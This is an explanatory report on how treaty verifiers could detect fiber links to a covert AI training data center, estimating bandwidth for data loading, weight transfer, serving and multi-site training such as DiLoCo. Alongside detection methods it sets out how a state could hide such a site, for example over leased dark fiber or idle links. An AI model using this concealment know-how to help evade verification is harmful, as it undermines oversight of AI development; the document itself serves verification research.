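# Detecting fiber links to a secret AI data center

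## What connects a data center to the outside world, and who would look for the connection

A data center is a building that houses many computers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Almost every data center exchanges data with other places over optical fibers, thin strands of glass that carry signals as light. The fibers run in cables that companies bury or hang from poles.

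Researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit how much computing anyone may use to train an AI system. A state that signed such an agreement but meant to break it could build a covert site, a data center hidden from the other parties. A verifier, the state or international body that checks whether the others comply, would have to find the site.

Suppose a verifier's analyst has only satellite images of a plain building outside a provincial town, with its own power line and a row of chillers, and an informant's report that a new fiber cable runs to it. The cable alone is almost no evidence of AI training, since hospitals, factories and telephone exchanges have fiber too. The analyst needs to know how much data the cable could carry, where it ends and who controls it. Knowing what a link consists of helps answer those questions.

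### Along the cable, from the building to the backbone

The outside fibers end at a panel in a locked room inside the building, where technicians plug them into the data center's network equipment. The cable leaves that room through an entrance conduit, a buried pipe that leads to a small underground vault near the edge of the property. Operators who worry about outages build two entrances on different sides, so that one digging accident cannot cut both cables.

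The spur begins past the vault and joins the site to a fiber route already in the ground. It may be a few hundred meters long or tens of kilometers, depending on how remote the building is. The spur is often the only new cable the site needs, so most physical traces of a new link lie along it. Its outward size is a poor guide to its capacity. The densest cables on the market hold 6,912 fibers in a sheath about three centimeters thick, and a crew digs much the same trench for one of them as for a cable of 24 fibers.

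Technicians fuse the fibers at the far end of the spur to spare fibers in a long-haul cable. Long-haul cables run between cities or regions, often beside a railway, highway or pipeline. The joint may sit in a sealed case in another underground vault, with only a lid above ground.

Light in good fiber loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometer, or 16 decibels over 80 km, which leaves about one-fortieth of the light. So carriers place amplifier huts along their long-haul routes, usually every 80 to 100 km. A hut is a small windowless shelter with an electricity supply, batteries and often a generator. Its amplifiers strengthen all the light in a fiber at once, without decoding the data. A covert site within about 80 km of the other end of its link may not need a hut. A more distant site that uses spare fibers in an existing route can put its amplifiers in the huts along that route.

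The route leads to a carrier exchange, a building where telephone and internet companies keep equipment and connect their networks. From there, data can pass to the backbone, the mesh of high-capacity routes that carries most long-distance traffic. A private link between two data centers can also cross the exchange on a patch cord without passing through a carrier's equipment.

### Dark fiber, lit service and the capacity of a pair

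Long-distance links generally use fibers in pairs, one for each direction. Each transmitter sends its data on one wavelength, or color, of light, and a fiber carries dozens of wavelengths at once. Filters combine the wavelengths at one end and separate them at the other.

Carriers sell the use of all this in two forms, and the difference matters a good deal to a verifier:

- Lit service: the carrier runs the transmission equipment and sells a stated capacity, for example 100 Gbps (gigabits per second) between two addresses. It can meter the traffic.
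- Dark fiber: the customer leases bare strands and attaches its own transmitters. The carrier knows which strands they are and where they end, but it does not handle the traffic, and the customer can raise the capacity by replacing the equipment at the ends.

Customers often take dark fiber under a long-term lease called an indefeasible right of use, or IRU. The customer gets exclusive use of particular strands, commonly for about twenty years, and usually pays much of the price in advance. "Indefeasible" means that the carrier cannot simply take the right back. The carrier normally still owns and repairs the cable. A state hiding a data center may not need a lease if it owns the carrier or has its own military network.

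One fiber pair can carry about 51 Tbps (terabits per second) in each direction. A modern system puts 64 wavelengths on each fiber, each carrying 800 Gbps. An 800 Gbps wavelength occupies about 150 GHz of spectrum, and the two bands that commercial amplifiers cover, the C and L bands, together offer roughly 9,600 GHz, enough for 64 wavelengths. The 51 Tbps is best treated as a planning figure, because noise builds up from one amplifier to the next and engineers have to run each wavelength more slowly on very long routes.

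Experimenters have already gone well beyond it. Yang, Sillekens and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of SCL-Band Transmission*, used a third band and reached 100.8 Tbps over 1,552 km. *133-Tbps 1040-km (13×80 km) Lumped-Amplified Transmission Over 22 THz in S-to-U-Band* (2025) reports 133 Tbps across thirteen amplified spans of 80 km. That result matters to a verifier because the fiber was standard. If such amplifiers reach the market, a carrier could more than double the capacity of cable already in the ground by changing only the equipment in the huts and at the ends. Larger gains still require new cable. *389.3-Tb/s 1017-km C-band Transmission over Field-Installed 12-Coupled-Core Fiber Cable* (2025) reports 389 Tbps over strands with twelve light-carrying cores each.

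The number of fiber pairs a site needs depends on what it does. A lone covert site may get by on less than one gigabit per second. Sites that train a single model together, in sync, may need several petabits per second (a petabit is 1,000 terabits), which takes about 20 pairs per petabit at 51 Tbps per pair. Those pairs would still fit in one trench, since a single 6,912-fiber cable has 3,456 pairs and could in principle carry some 177 petabits per second over a short spur.

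### Why anyone would look

How well a limit on AI training works depends on how well the verifier knows where the chips are. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP, or arithmetic operations in total. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much. They would also ban keeping chips with the combined computing power of more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Other drafts set the training limit as high as 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

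Rules of this kind apply only to declared sites, the data centers that a state has reported and inspectors may visit. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into stopping violations at monitored sites, tracking newly made chips, and finding chips already hidden elsewhere. They expect the last of these to fail first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks.

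Their reason is that small data centers look like other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusual cooling equipment for a building of its size. The chillers for 1,000 chips resemble those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think a verifier could rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state were trying to hide them. There may well be enough chips for such a site. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would stay unaccounted for after further tracing.

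The searchers would include intelligence agencies, treaty inspectors and private researchers. Intelligence agencies would use national technical means (a state's own satellites, signals collection and other sensors), and inspectors would have whatever access the treaty grants. Private researchers already do some of this work. The research organization Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that hold 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, though it was looking for large sites that nobody had hidden.

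How much a searcher can learn about a cable depends heavily on whether the government being inspected cooperates. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes unilateral verification, which a state carries out without the other side's help, from cooperative verification, in which the inspected state tries to prove its own compliance. A cooperating government could order its carriers to hand over lease records and traffic meters. A government with a covert site would have strong reasons to withhold or falsify them, so a searcher would have to rely mostly on unilateral methods.

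### What the verification literature says about links

It says very little. Three broad surveys of verification methods show how little, and also why.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods. A state could use five of them from outside: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three more are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The other two, location tracking and automatic reporting, depend on features built into the chips. None of the ten uses a site's external network connection. The closest the paper comes is in a table of complementary methods, which suggests that national intelligence services could gather information on construction, personnel movements and "communications" that might point to a concealed data center. The paper also says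 an agreement might set a networking limit for data centers, but it doesn't propose a way to measure networking from outside.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists these intelligence methods: visual and infrared satellites, sensors for underground construction, human sources, power grid analysis, financial intelligence, tracking of AI specialists, and cyber operations and communication surveillance. The last of these could cover a data center's links, but Scher and Thiergart say only that it might focus on AI developers, data centers and chip producers. They note that joint monitoring of traffic into and out of data centers may be desirable because it would make a trained model harder to smuggle out, but they treat it as out of scope. They do examine network capacity inside known facilities closely. One of their proposals would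 let chips in groups of 128 communicate freely with each other but limit each group's communication with everything else to about one megabit per second, which is enough to answer users' questions but far too little for the groups to train a model together.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each of which should be able to verify compliance without the others: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The network taps copy data passing between chips or servers in clusters the verifier already knows about, so they can't help find hidden ones. To find hidden clusters, the paper relies on tracking chips from the factory onward and on people disclosing what they know. It treats satellite images, open-source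 information and suppliers' documents as supplements that a determined state could evade.

The neglect of cables is partly deliberate. Scher and Thiergart argue that a verifier should track chips rather than hunt for buildings, because fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, while hundreds of data centers draw more than 10 megawatts and the sites that matter may be smaller still. The argument is good for chips that have not yet left the factory, but weaker for chips sold before monitoring began, which a covert site would most likely use.

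The gap extends beyond these three surveys. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals and found satellite surveillance in six and cyber or signals intelligence in two. Their table has no category for network links.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) treats cables as a clue to underwater data centers, each of which needs at least one cable from shore for power and data. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay or repair submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cable. These are commercial vessels with transponders, so they can in principle be tracked. The idea works poorly on land, because a crew burying fiber has no transponder and because utility connections use abundant and inexpensive civil engineering, as Teague and colleagues observe of construction in general.

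### Finding, confirming and tracing

Evidence from a link can serve three different tasks, and the same cable may be worthless for one and valuable for another.

To find an unknown site, an analyst has to search a whole country without a suspected location, and many of the fiber links there will be innocent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Nearly all of these will have fiber, as will a far larger number of offices, factories and mobile phone masts. An analyst who flagged every new spur would have too many false leads to investigate. A search by cable makes sense only with a further filter, such as unusual capacity or a route to a place with no obvious customer.

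Confirming a suspected site is a narrower job than finding one, because other evidence has already pointed to the building. Baker and colleagues describe inspections in which open-source information or satellite images suggest a site and inspectors then visit it. The analyst can ask whether a cable reaches the building, how many separate routes lead out of it, and whether a supposed warehouse has far more fiber than a warehouse could use.

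To trace a partner, the verifier starts from a data center it already knows, declared or discovered, and follows its fibers outward to others that may be training the same model. This would be useful in a case Scher and Thiergart describe, where a state divides 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide each one. Harack and colleagues assume for planning purposes that training dispersed in this way will work with little loss of efficiency. But the 20 sites would have to exchange data throughout the run, so an analyst who knows one site already knows where one end of a link is.

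## How much bandwidth a single secret training site needs

When a secret site trains a model alone, the chips that exchange updates are all on one campus, so the heaviest traffic stays there. An outside link then has six possible uses.

| Use | When the site needs it | Can work go on without a link? |
|---|---|---|
| Loading training data | Once per run, sometimes with additions | Yes, once the data is inside |
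| Remote operation and monitoring | Continuously | Yes, if the staff work on site |
| Software updates | Every few weeks or months | Yes, a run can finish on old software |
| Moving finished weights out | Once per model, or regularly for backups | Yes, training does not depend on it |
| Reinforcement learning with outside tools or websites | Continuously during that stage | Mostly, with copies of the tools and websites inside |
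| Serving a model to users elsewhere | Continuously | No, but another data center can do the serving |

### Loading the data and taking the weights out

File sizes are measured in bytes and link speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. One terabyte (TB, a trillion bytes) therefore takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to send over a 1 Gbps link at its full rate. Real transfers are somewhat slower.

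Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about four characters, or 4 bytes. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens, or about 132 TB. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts, of which 49 billion are active for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the run took about 10^25 operations. That is ten times the limit Scher and colleagues propose, so 132 TB is a fair estimate of the text a serious violation would need.

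Stored text can be smaller still, because it compresses well. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, released as about 50 TB of compressed files. The text came from 7.2 petabytes (PB, thousands of terabytes) of raw web archives.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an example of a large finished model. Its model card (2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, so the weights take up about 1.4 TB. They would take up 5.6 TB at the 2 bytes per parameter that developers often use during training. For an upper bound, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical future run with 72 trillion parameters and 2,000 trillion tokens, though it would draw 10 gigawatts, far too much to hide.

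| What moves | Size | 1 Gbps | 10 Gbps | 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, *DeepSeek-V4* | 132 TB | 12 days | 29 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Compressed text collection, Oepen and colleagues | 50 TB | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Raw web archives, Oepen and colleagues | 7.2 PB | 1.8 years | 67 days | 6.7 days |
| Video collection (assumed size) | 10 PB | 2.5 years | 93 days | 9.3 days |
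| Training text for the imaginary run, Epoch AI | 8 PB | 2 years | 74 days | 7.4 days |
| Weights of Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| The same weights at 2 bytes | 5.6 TB | 12 hours | 75 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Weights for the imaginary run at 2 bytes, Epoch AI | 144 TB | 13 days | 32 hours | 3.2 hours |

A 10 Gbps link would carry all of DeepSeek's training text to the site in a little over a day. Epoch AI uses that speed as its example of an enterprise internet connection, so such a link would not stand out.

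The site could work with less bandwidth, because training can start before all the data has arrived. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would finish DeepSeek's run in about four weeks, using text at about 0.44 Gbps. Even the hypothetical run, spread over 100 days, would use text at only 7.4 Gbps.

A covert site could generate some of its training data on its own chips instead of bringing it in from outside, though those chips could not train the model at the same time. The training text for the openly published family of models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026) includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, meaning text that other models wrote.

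The size of the link starts to matter with video and raw web archives. Importing 10 PB within two weeks would require about 66 Gbps. A state could usually avoid this by first preparing the data at an ordinary data center with no connection to the violation. Oepen and colleagues' filtering, for example, shrank their archives by a factor of more than 100. Couriers can also carry drives in by hand. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) reports that four Chinese engineers flew 80 TB of training data to Malaysia this way in March 2025.

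Sending the trained weights out takes less bandwidth than bringing the training data in. Transferring Kimi K3's weights would take about three hours at 1 Gbps, or the operator could spread the transfer over a month at 4 Mbps if a burst of traffic seemed risky. Some operators may also want to keep copies of the partly trained model elsewhere, in case of a fire or a raid. Sending a copy every week at 2 bytes per parameter would use an average of 74 Mbps.

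### Running the site from a distance

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), Naci Cankaya lists three main kinds of traffic between an AI data center and the outside world: service to users, diagnostics and administrative access. A covert site may have no users, in which case its main traffic would be diagnostics and administrative access.

Operators seldom publish how much traffic comes from chip monitoring, remote administration and security cameras, but even a generous estimate is small. If each of 10,000 chips reported 50 readings of 100 bytes every ten seconds, the total would be 40 Mbps. An engineer typing commands and reading logs adds almost nothing. Security cameras could easily use the most bandwidth, since 100 cameras at 4 Mbps each would send 400 Mbps to a distant guardroom. The total is under half a gigabit per second, and most of that traffic would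 stay inside the building if the guards and engineers worked there.

Some operators already keep part of this traffic off outside networks. In *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity*, O'Brien (2026) writes that many operators put an air gap between the controls for power and cooling and their other computers, so that no network connects the two. Staff often cross the gap with USB drives or a remote login. Another option is a data diode, a device whose hardware separates incoming from outgoing traffic. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data center operators, describes diodes that send readings out but block commands from coming in. A site described as "air-gapped" may therefore still have a cable running to it.

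Software updates are occasional and small. A full set of new software might come to 100 GB, which takes 13 minutes to send at 1 Gbps. A training run can finish on the software it started with, and changing software mid-run is risky. The usual reason to update quickly is to close security holes that an attacker could reach over a network, which matters less at a site with no outside network connection.

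### Reinforcement learning with outside tools

After training a model on text, developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and the training reinforces whatever worked. The tasks may involve tools, such as a program that runs the model's code or a browser that opens websites. If any of these tools were outside the building, the site would need a connection to them throughout this stage.

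Most tools a model uses can run inside the site. The platform DeepSeek built for the models in *DeepSeek-V4* runs hundreds of thousands of isolated tool environments at once. A state could install a similar platform and let its model write and test code, search documents or use office software without sending any data off the site.

Live websites are more difficult. If 10,000 attempts ran at the same time, each opening a page every ten seconds, the traffic would be 0.8 Gbps for pages of 100 kilobytes, mostly text. Full pages with images, at around 2 megabytes each, would take 16 Gbps. That flow would be sustained and much larger than the operations traffic.

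A stored copy of the web would be enough for many tasks. For scale, the 7.2 PB of archives behind HPLT 3.0 include 57 complete snapshots from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. A model can't use a copy to book a flight or read today's news, so training only on copies might make it worse at such tasks. The operator could accept that, or move the weights to another data center for the live-web stage. Outside websites are convenient for this kind of training but not necessary, so a state with a strong reason to hide would probably give them up.

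### Why a well-guarded site may be quiet anyway

A lack of traffic is not necessarily suspicious, because honest AI data centers may also have quiet links. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Security advice for valuable models is therefore to limit outgoing data, and developers have begun to restrict how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

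Limiting a site's outbound bandwidth helps protect model weights because the weights are large. If a site's only outbound connection can carry 100 GB a day, or about 9 Mbps, a thief who controlled every computer inside would still need 14 days to send out Kimi K3's weights, and the guards would have that long to notice. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits of this kind that the company had already introduced. Anthropic called them preliminary, expected to lower them over time, and said it might eventually have to move its weights to air-gapped networks.

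*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stricter rules for companies that expect attacks by the most capable intelligence services. The draft would prohibit any connection between the training network and external networks. The weights would be kept in even more isolated areas, each within a single facility, and hardware would cap the rate at which data could leave. Incoming data would wait in a separate staging area for automated checks and human review. A site that followed the draft would therefore load its data in batches and otherwise have very little outside traffic.

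The draft allows encrypted links between an operator's own facilities, for example from a data center to a research office in a city, as long as every facility meets the same security rules. So an analyst may find a fiber cable running to a lawful site even though neither end is connected to the public internet.

Government guidance also supports this, but less strongly. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary of draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, quotes advice that data centers should sometimes use physical air-gapping to protect training data.

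Many data centers serve customers and have busy links, and drafts and early measures do not show that most AI sites are quiet today. But a state that trained a forbidden model would have an even stronger motive than a company to guard the weights, because a stolen copy would also prove the violation. An analyst should therefore expect little traffic from a covert training site and should not clear a building because its link is idle. A quiet link is also weak evidence of guilt, since a careful lawful developer would have one too.

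### Serving users, the use that needs a lasting link

Serving a model works against the security measures because a developer cannot cap outgoing data below what its users need. Serving is also the only use that requires data to keep leaving the site for as long as it continues.

Cankaya estimated the traffic from figures DeepSeek had published about its service. A group of 256 Nvidia chips would produce about 385,000 tokens per second. Chat services commonly send each token as soon as the model produces it, with formatting that brings it to about 250 bytes. At that size, the group would send 0.77 Gbps, and a data center with 200,000 chips would send about 600 Gbps.

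Most of those 250 bytes are formatting. In Cankaya's example, a 228-character message delivers only the word "Hello". An operator who wanted a smaller link could send plain text to a second building and add the formatting there.

Compressing the text would reduce the required bandwidth further. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) uses a small language model to predict each next token. When the prediction is good, recording the token that came next takes only a few bits. A receiver with the same small model can rebuild the text exactly. This method reduced real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size, and tuning the small model to the subject reduced them to about 9%.

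| How the text leaves | 10,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token, 250 bytes each | 30 Gbps | 600 Gbps |
| Plain text, 4 bytes per token | 0.5 Gbps | 10 Gbps |
| Plain text compressed to a tenth | 0.05 Gbps | 1 Gbps |

Other estimates support the lower rows. Rinberg and colleagues guess that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, which averages 93 Mbps, and a commenter on their post put the figure at 1 to 10 TB per data center. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the 2024 Redwood Research post that set out the idea of capping uploads, Ryan Greenblatt expected a top model's lifetime output to be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights. Kimi K3's weights are 1.4 TB, and output a thousand times that size, spread over one year, would average about 0.36 Gbps.

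These estimates are rough, and some services would need more bandwidth. Coding assistants send long files to the model with each request. In an informal count among about 20 colleagues, Rinberg et al. found roughly 20 times as much data going in as coming out. If that ratio held for plain text at 200,000 chips, about 190 Gbps would flow inward. Video needs even more bandwidth per user, and sending 10,000 users a 5 Mbps stream each would take 50 Gbps. Cankaya also priced monitoring equipment for total outside traffic of 60 Tbps, 100 times the estimate for text, but as a test of cost rather than a forecast.

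A state would also have practical reasons not to serve the model from the covert site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that serving works better near users, because they notice delays, while training depends much less on location. A remote site therefore suits training better than serving. Once the model is finished, the state can send its weights to an ordinary data center near its users within hours, although it then has to hide the model from anyone who inspects that data center.

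The site's operator may not want outside users at all. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to get a growing share of a model's value from using it for their own research, including research on better AI. Thousands of copies of the model could do this research inside the site and send out only their conclusions. The chips would be as busy as in a commercial service, but the link would carry almost no traffic.

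A state would need a link of hundreds of gigabits per second or more in steady use only if the site served a very large number of users in the conventional way or worked continuously with other sites. Serving users on that scale would still leave little physical trace, because 600 Gbps fits on one 800 Gbps wavelength in a single fiber pair. Joint training can require far more bandwidth. Epoch AI's hypothetical run across 23 data centers would need 6 Pbps between neighboring sites.

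## How much bandwidth is needed to train one model across several sites

A state can make its chips harder to find by spreading them over several small buildings, as in Scher and Thiergart's example of 100,000 H100s at 20 sites. Chips at different sites then have to exchange results over links between the buildings.

Companies split their clusters for other reasons. One is limited power and cooling (Shilov 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*). Li, Yu and Wu (2026) call it increasingly impractical to keep all the chips for a large run in one building or even one region. According to Epoch AI, US utilities take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer the largest single site they can power, because splitting a run takes more engineering work and creates more ways for the run to fail.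 It sees little advantage in very small data centers "except perhaps for concealing them".

The links between sites could expose such a state. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears that split training will defeat regulators overstated. The article argues that even if each building were small enough to escape notice, the owner would have to connect them with huge amounts of fiber, whose construction would be easy to track. Whether that is right depends on how much fiber the training run needs.

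### The basic relation

The simplest way to split a training run across sites is data parallelism. Each site keeps a complete copy of the model, and at each training step the sites divide a batch of text among themselves. Each site uses its share to calculate a gradient, which is a list of numbers for how every parameter should change. The sites then average their gradients and all make the same change, which keeps their copies identical. Training is called synchronous when the sites do this at every step.

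A gradient has one number for each parameter, so the bandwidth follows directly:

bandwidth = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ time available for each exchange

Sites training a model with 2 trillion parameters, which is between DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 in size, would send 32 terabits per exchange at 16 bits per parameter. If they exchange at every 10-second step, they need 3.2 Tbps. If they exchange only every 500 steps, they have 5,000 seconds and need 6.4 Gbps. Also rounding each number to 4 bits reduces this to 1.6 Gbps.

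Even 3.2 Tbps fits on four of the 64 wavelengths in one fiber pair. A state with a single spare pair between two sites could exchange updates at every training step and leave most of the pair's capacity unused.

The number of sites changes the bandwidth each site needs by less than a factor of two. Two sites send each other their full gradients. Larger groups often pass pieces of the gradient around a ring, so each site sends 2(M − 1)/M times the gradient's size, where M is the number of sites, or 1.75 times for eight sites. If the sites send both ways around the ring, each link carries roughly one gradient's worth of data in each direction per exchange.

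The time available for each exchange matters much more. The 3.2 Tbps figure assumes that an exchange can take as long as a step, but in strictly synchronous training it can't, because the next step has to start from the averaged result. Sites can send the parts of the gradient they finish first while they calculate the rest, but they still have to wait for some of the exchange. If the sites stopped calculating during every exchange, and the operator accepted a delay of only 5%, they would have half a second to send 32 terabits, which takes 64 Tbps, or two fiber pairs.

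Ten seconds is also a long step for a large group of chips. Suppose that 100 billion of the model's parameters are active for each token and that a batch has 60 million tokens, close to the 63 million Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek-V3, an older model. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 9 seconds per step, and 100,000 would take about 0.9 seconds. The link for the larger group depends on how long the operator is willing to wait:

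| How 100,000 H100s exchange at every step | Bandwidth | Fiber pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely while calculating | 36 Tbps | 1 |
| While stopped, with the run taking 25% longer | 142 Tbps | 3 |
| While stopped, with the run taking 5% longer | 711 Tbps | 14 |

A company racing its competitors might pay for 14 pairs. A state that cared more about secrecy could lease three and wait.

The bandwidth a site needs does not depend on how many chips it has. A site with 500 chips has to send as large a gradient as a site with 50,000 in the same run. Spreading the chips across more sites therefore makes each building easier to hide, but it adds links without making each one smaller. A small warehouse with terabits of capacity would look more unusual than a large data center with the same connection.

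If each site holds a full copy of the model, memory sets a minimum site size. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the 2-trillion-parameter model needs about 32 TB. At 80 GB per H100, each site needs at least 400 chips, not counting memory for working data. Smaller sites could each hold only some of the model's layers and pass intermediate results to the next site. With 10,000 16-bit values per token and a batch of 60 million tokens, each link would carry about 1 Tbps in each direction, so the sites would still need large links unless they also compressed the results.

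### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

The petabit figures come from the hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across the eastern United States that Epoch AI described in October 2025. Epoch AI chose 23 gas power plants, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data center beside each one. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect the data centers.

The data centers would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips and train the 72-trillion-parameter model on its 2,000 trillion tokens in about 100 days. Epoch AI derived the link as follows:

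1. Larger batches stop helping much beyond a certain size, which Epoch AI put at 1.1 billion tokens for this run. The run would then need about 1.8 million steps, or one every 4.8 seconds.
2. To keep the delay under 5%, the sites would have to finish each exchange within 250 milliseconds.
3. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so a trip around the ring takes 24 milliseconds. Distance is therefore a minor obstacle.
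4. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits. A link of 6 Pbps sends it in about 190 milliseconds, for a total of roughly 220 with the travel time.

A 6 Pbps link takes about 120 fiber pairs. Epoch AI estimated that burying the cable, mostly along highways, would cost $290 million and the switches another $120 million. The $410 million total is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, excluding chips, so anyone who could afford the data centers could afford the link. However, Epoch AI expects it to be difficult to get permits for construction across many states.

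This is the kind of project the Transformer article refers to. Few routes are likely to have 120 spare fiber pairs, so the builder would probably have to bury new cable for most of the 4,800 km. But the design is a poor guide to a covert run. It would use 5 × 10^28 operations, 50,000 times the limit Scher and colleagues propose, and its smallest site would draw about 300 megawatts. A verifier would find sites that large before needing to look for the cable.

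The 6 Pbps figure also depends on the sites doing nothing else while they exchange gradients, which Epoch AI calls a pessimistic assumption. If the exchange could take the full 4.8 seconds, sending the same gradient would need only about 240 Tbps, or five fiber pairs. Real synchronous training would need something in between.

### Links that developers have already used

Developers have split large training runs for several years, at first over short distances. Google used data parallelism across nearby buildings to train Gemini 2.5, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis described a group of sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, that Google was equipping with high-bandwidth fiber. Three of the sites were about 24 km apart, and another was about 80 km away.

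NVIDIA tested a longer distance with a model of 340 billion parameters. It first trained the model on 3,072 chips in a Chicago data center, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. Training across the two sites ran at over 96% of the single-site speed.

The delay hardly mattered because chips in each data center first combined their gradients locally, so only the combined result had to cross the long link. The software also split that result into chunks and sent them while the chips were calculating. NVIDIA's account doesn't give the bandwidth, but dividing the gradient's size by the step time gives a rough guess. A 340-billion-parameter gradient at 16 bits per parameter is 5.4 terabits, so if each step took ten seconds, the link would need about 540 Gbps, less than one modern wavelength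 can carry.

Companies can now buy such a connection as a product. In *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that the cloud company WhiteFiber has joined two data centers 83 km apart over 12 strands of dark fiber from the carrier Zayo. The link carries 136 Tbps, with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. The link could exchange the gradient of the 2-trillion-parameter model in about a quarter of a second. DriveNets, which supplied the network equipment, says in its case study *Scale-across AI* that the reasons for using two sites were power, cooling and space.

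For a verifier, the source of the fiber matters more than the speed of the link. WhiteFiber got 136 Tbps across 83 km of Georgia by using six pairs of a carrier's dark fiber instead of laying its own cable. A state that controlled a carrier could connect two covert sites the same way, and an analyst looking for trenches would see at most the spurs linking each site to the carrier's cable.

Even six pairs may be more than a state would need. Deaton, of the US research network operator Internet2, describes a link for AI research that carries 57.6 Tbps over 300 km on one fiber pair. Internet2 planned to extend the network to five data centers over more than 3,400 km, with a total capacity above 138 Tbps.

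### Training with fewer exchanges

Low-communication training reduces the bandwidth needed by letting each site work alone for many steps. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for a fixed number of steps, then sends the change in its parameters since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, use the average to update the model, and continue training from the updated version.

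Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's developers went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs from that of synchronous training. The original method also sent everything at once. With 500 ten-second steps between exchanges, a site that paused training for 5% of the time would have 250 seconds to send 32 terabits. That takes 128 Gbps, compared with 6.4 Gbps if the transfer were spread over the whole interval. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, reduced the peak bandwidth by dividing the model into fragments and sending them in turn while training continued.

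Google's newest version removes the need for the sites to keep pace with each other. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, call each independent group of chips a learner and add a central program, the syncer, that runs on ordinary processors. In their main experiments the method works like this:

1. Each of eight learners trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data.
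2. The developers divide the model into 24 fragments of roughly equal size. One fragment is due for exchange at each step, so every fragment gets its turn once in 24 steps.
3. The syncer collects the due fragment from learners that are ready. It needs only one, but waits briefly for others. It skips any learner that has failed or fallen far behind.
4. The syncer compares each learner's fragment with the last shared version and combines the changes, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data.
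5. It sends the updated fragment back, and the learners overwrite their own. They have kept training in the meantime, since an exchange may take up to two steps.

In a published simulation, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary data parallelism. The simulation trained a model with 5 billion parameters across eight data centers, with one-second steps and chips calculating 95% of the time. Most of the saving comes from exchanging one fragment of the model at a time, which cuts the requirement to 3.3 Gbps. Sending 4 bits per number instead of 16 lowers it to 0.84 Gbps. The basic relation gives a similar figure, since sending 5 billion parameters at 4 bits each every 24 seconds takes 0.83 Gbps, before any allowance for the number of sites.

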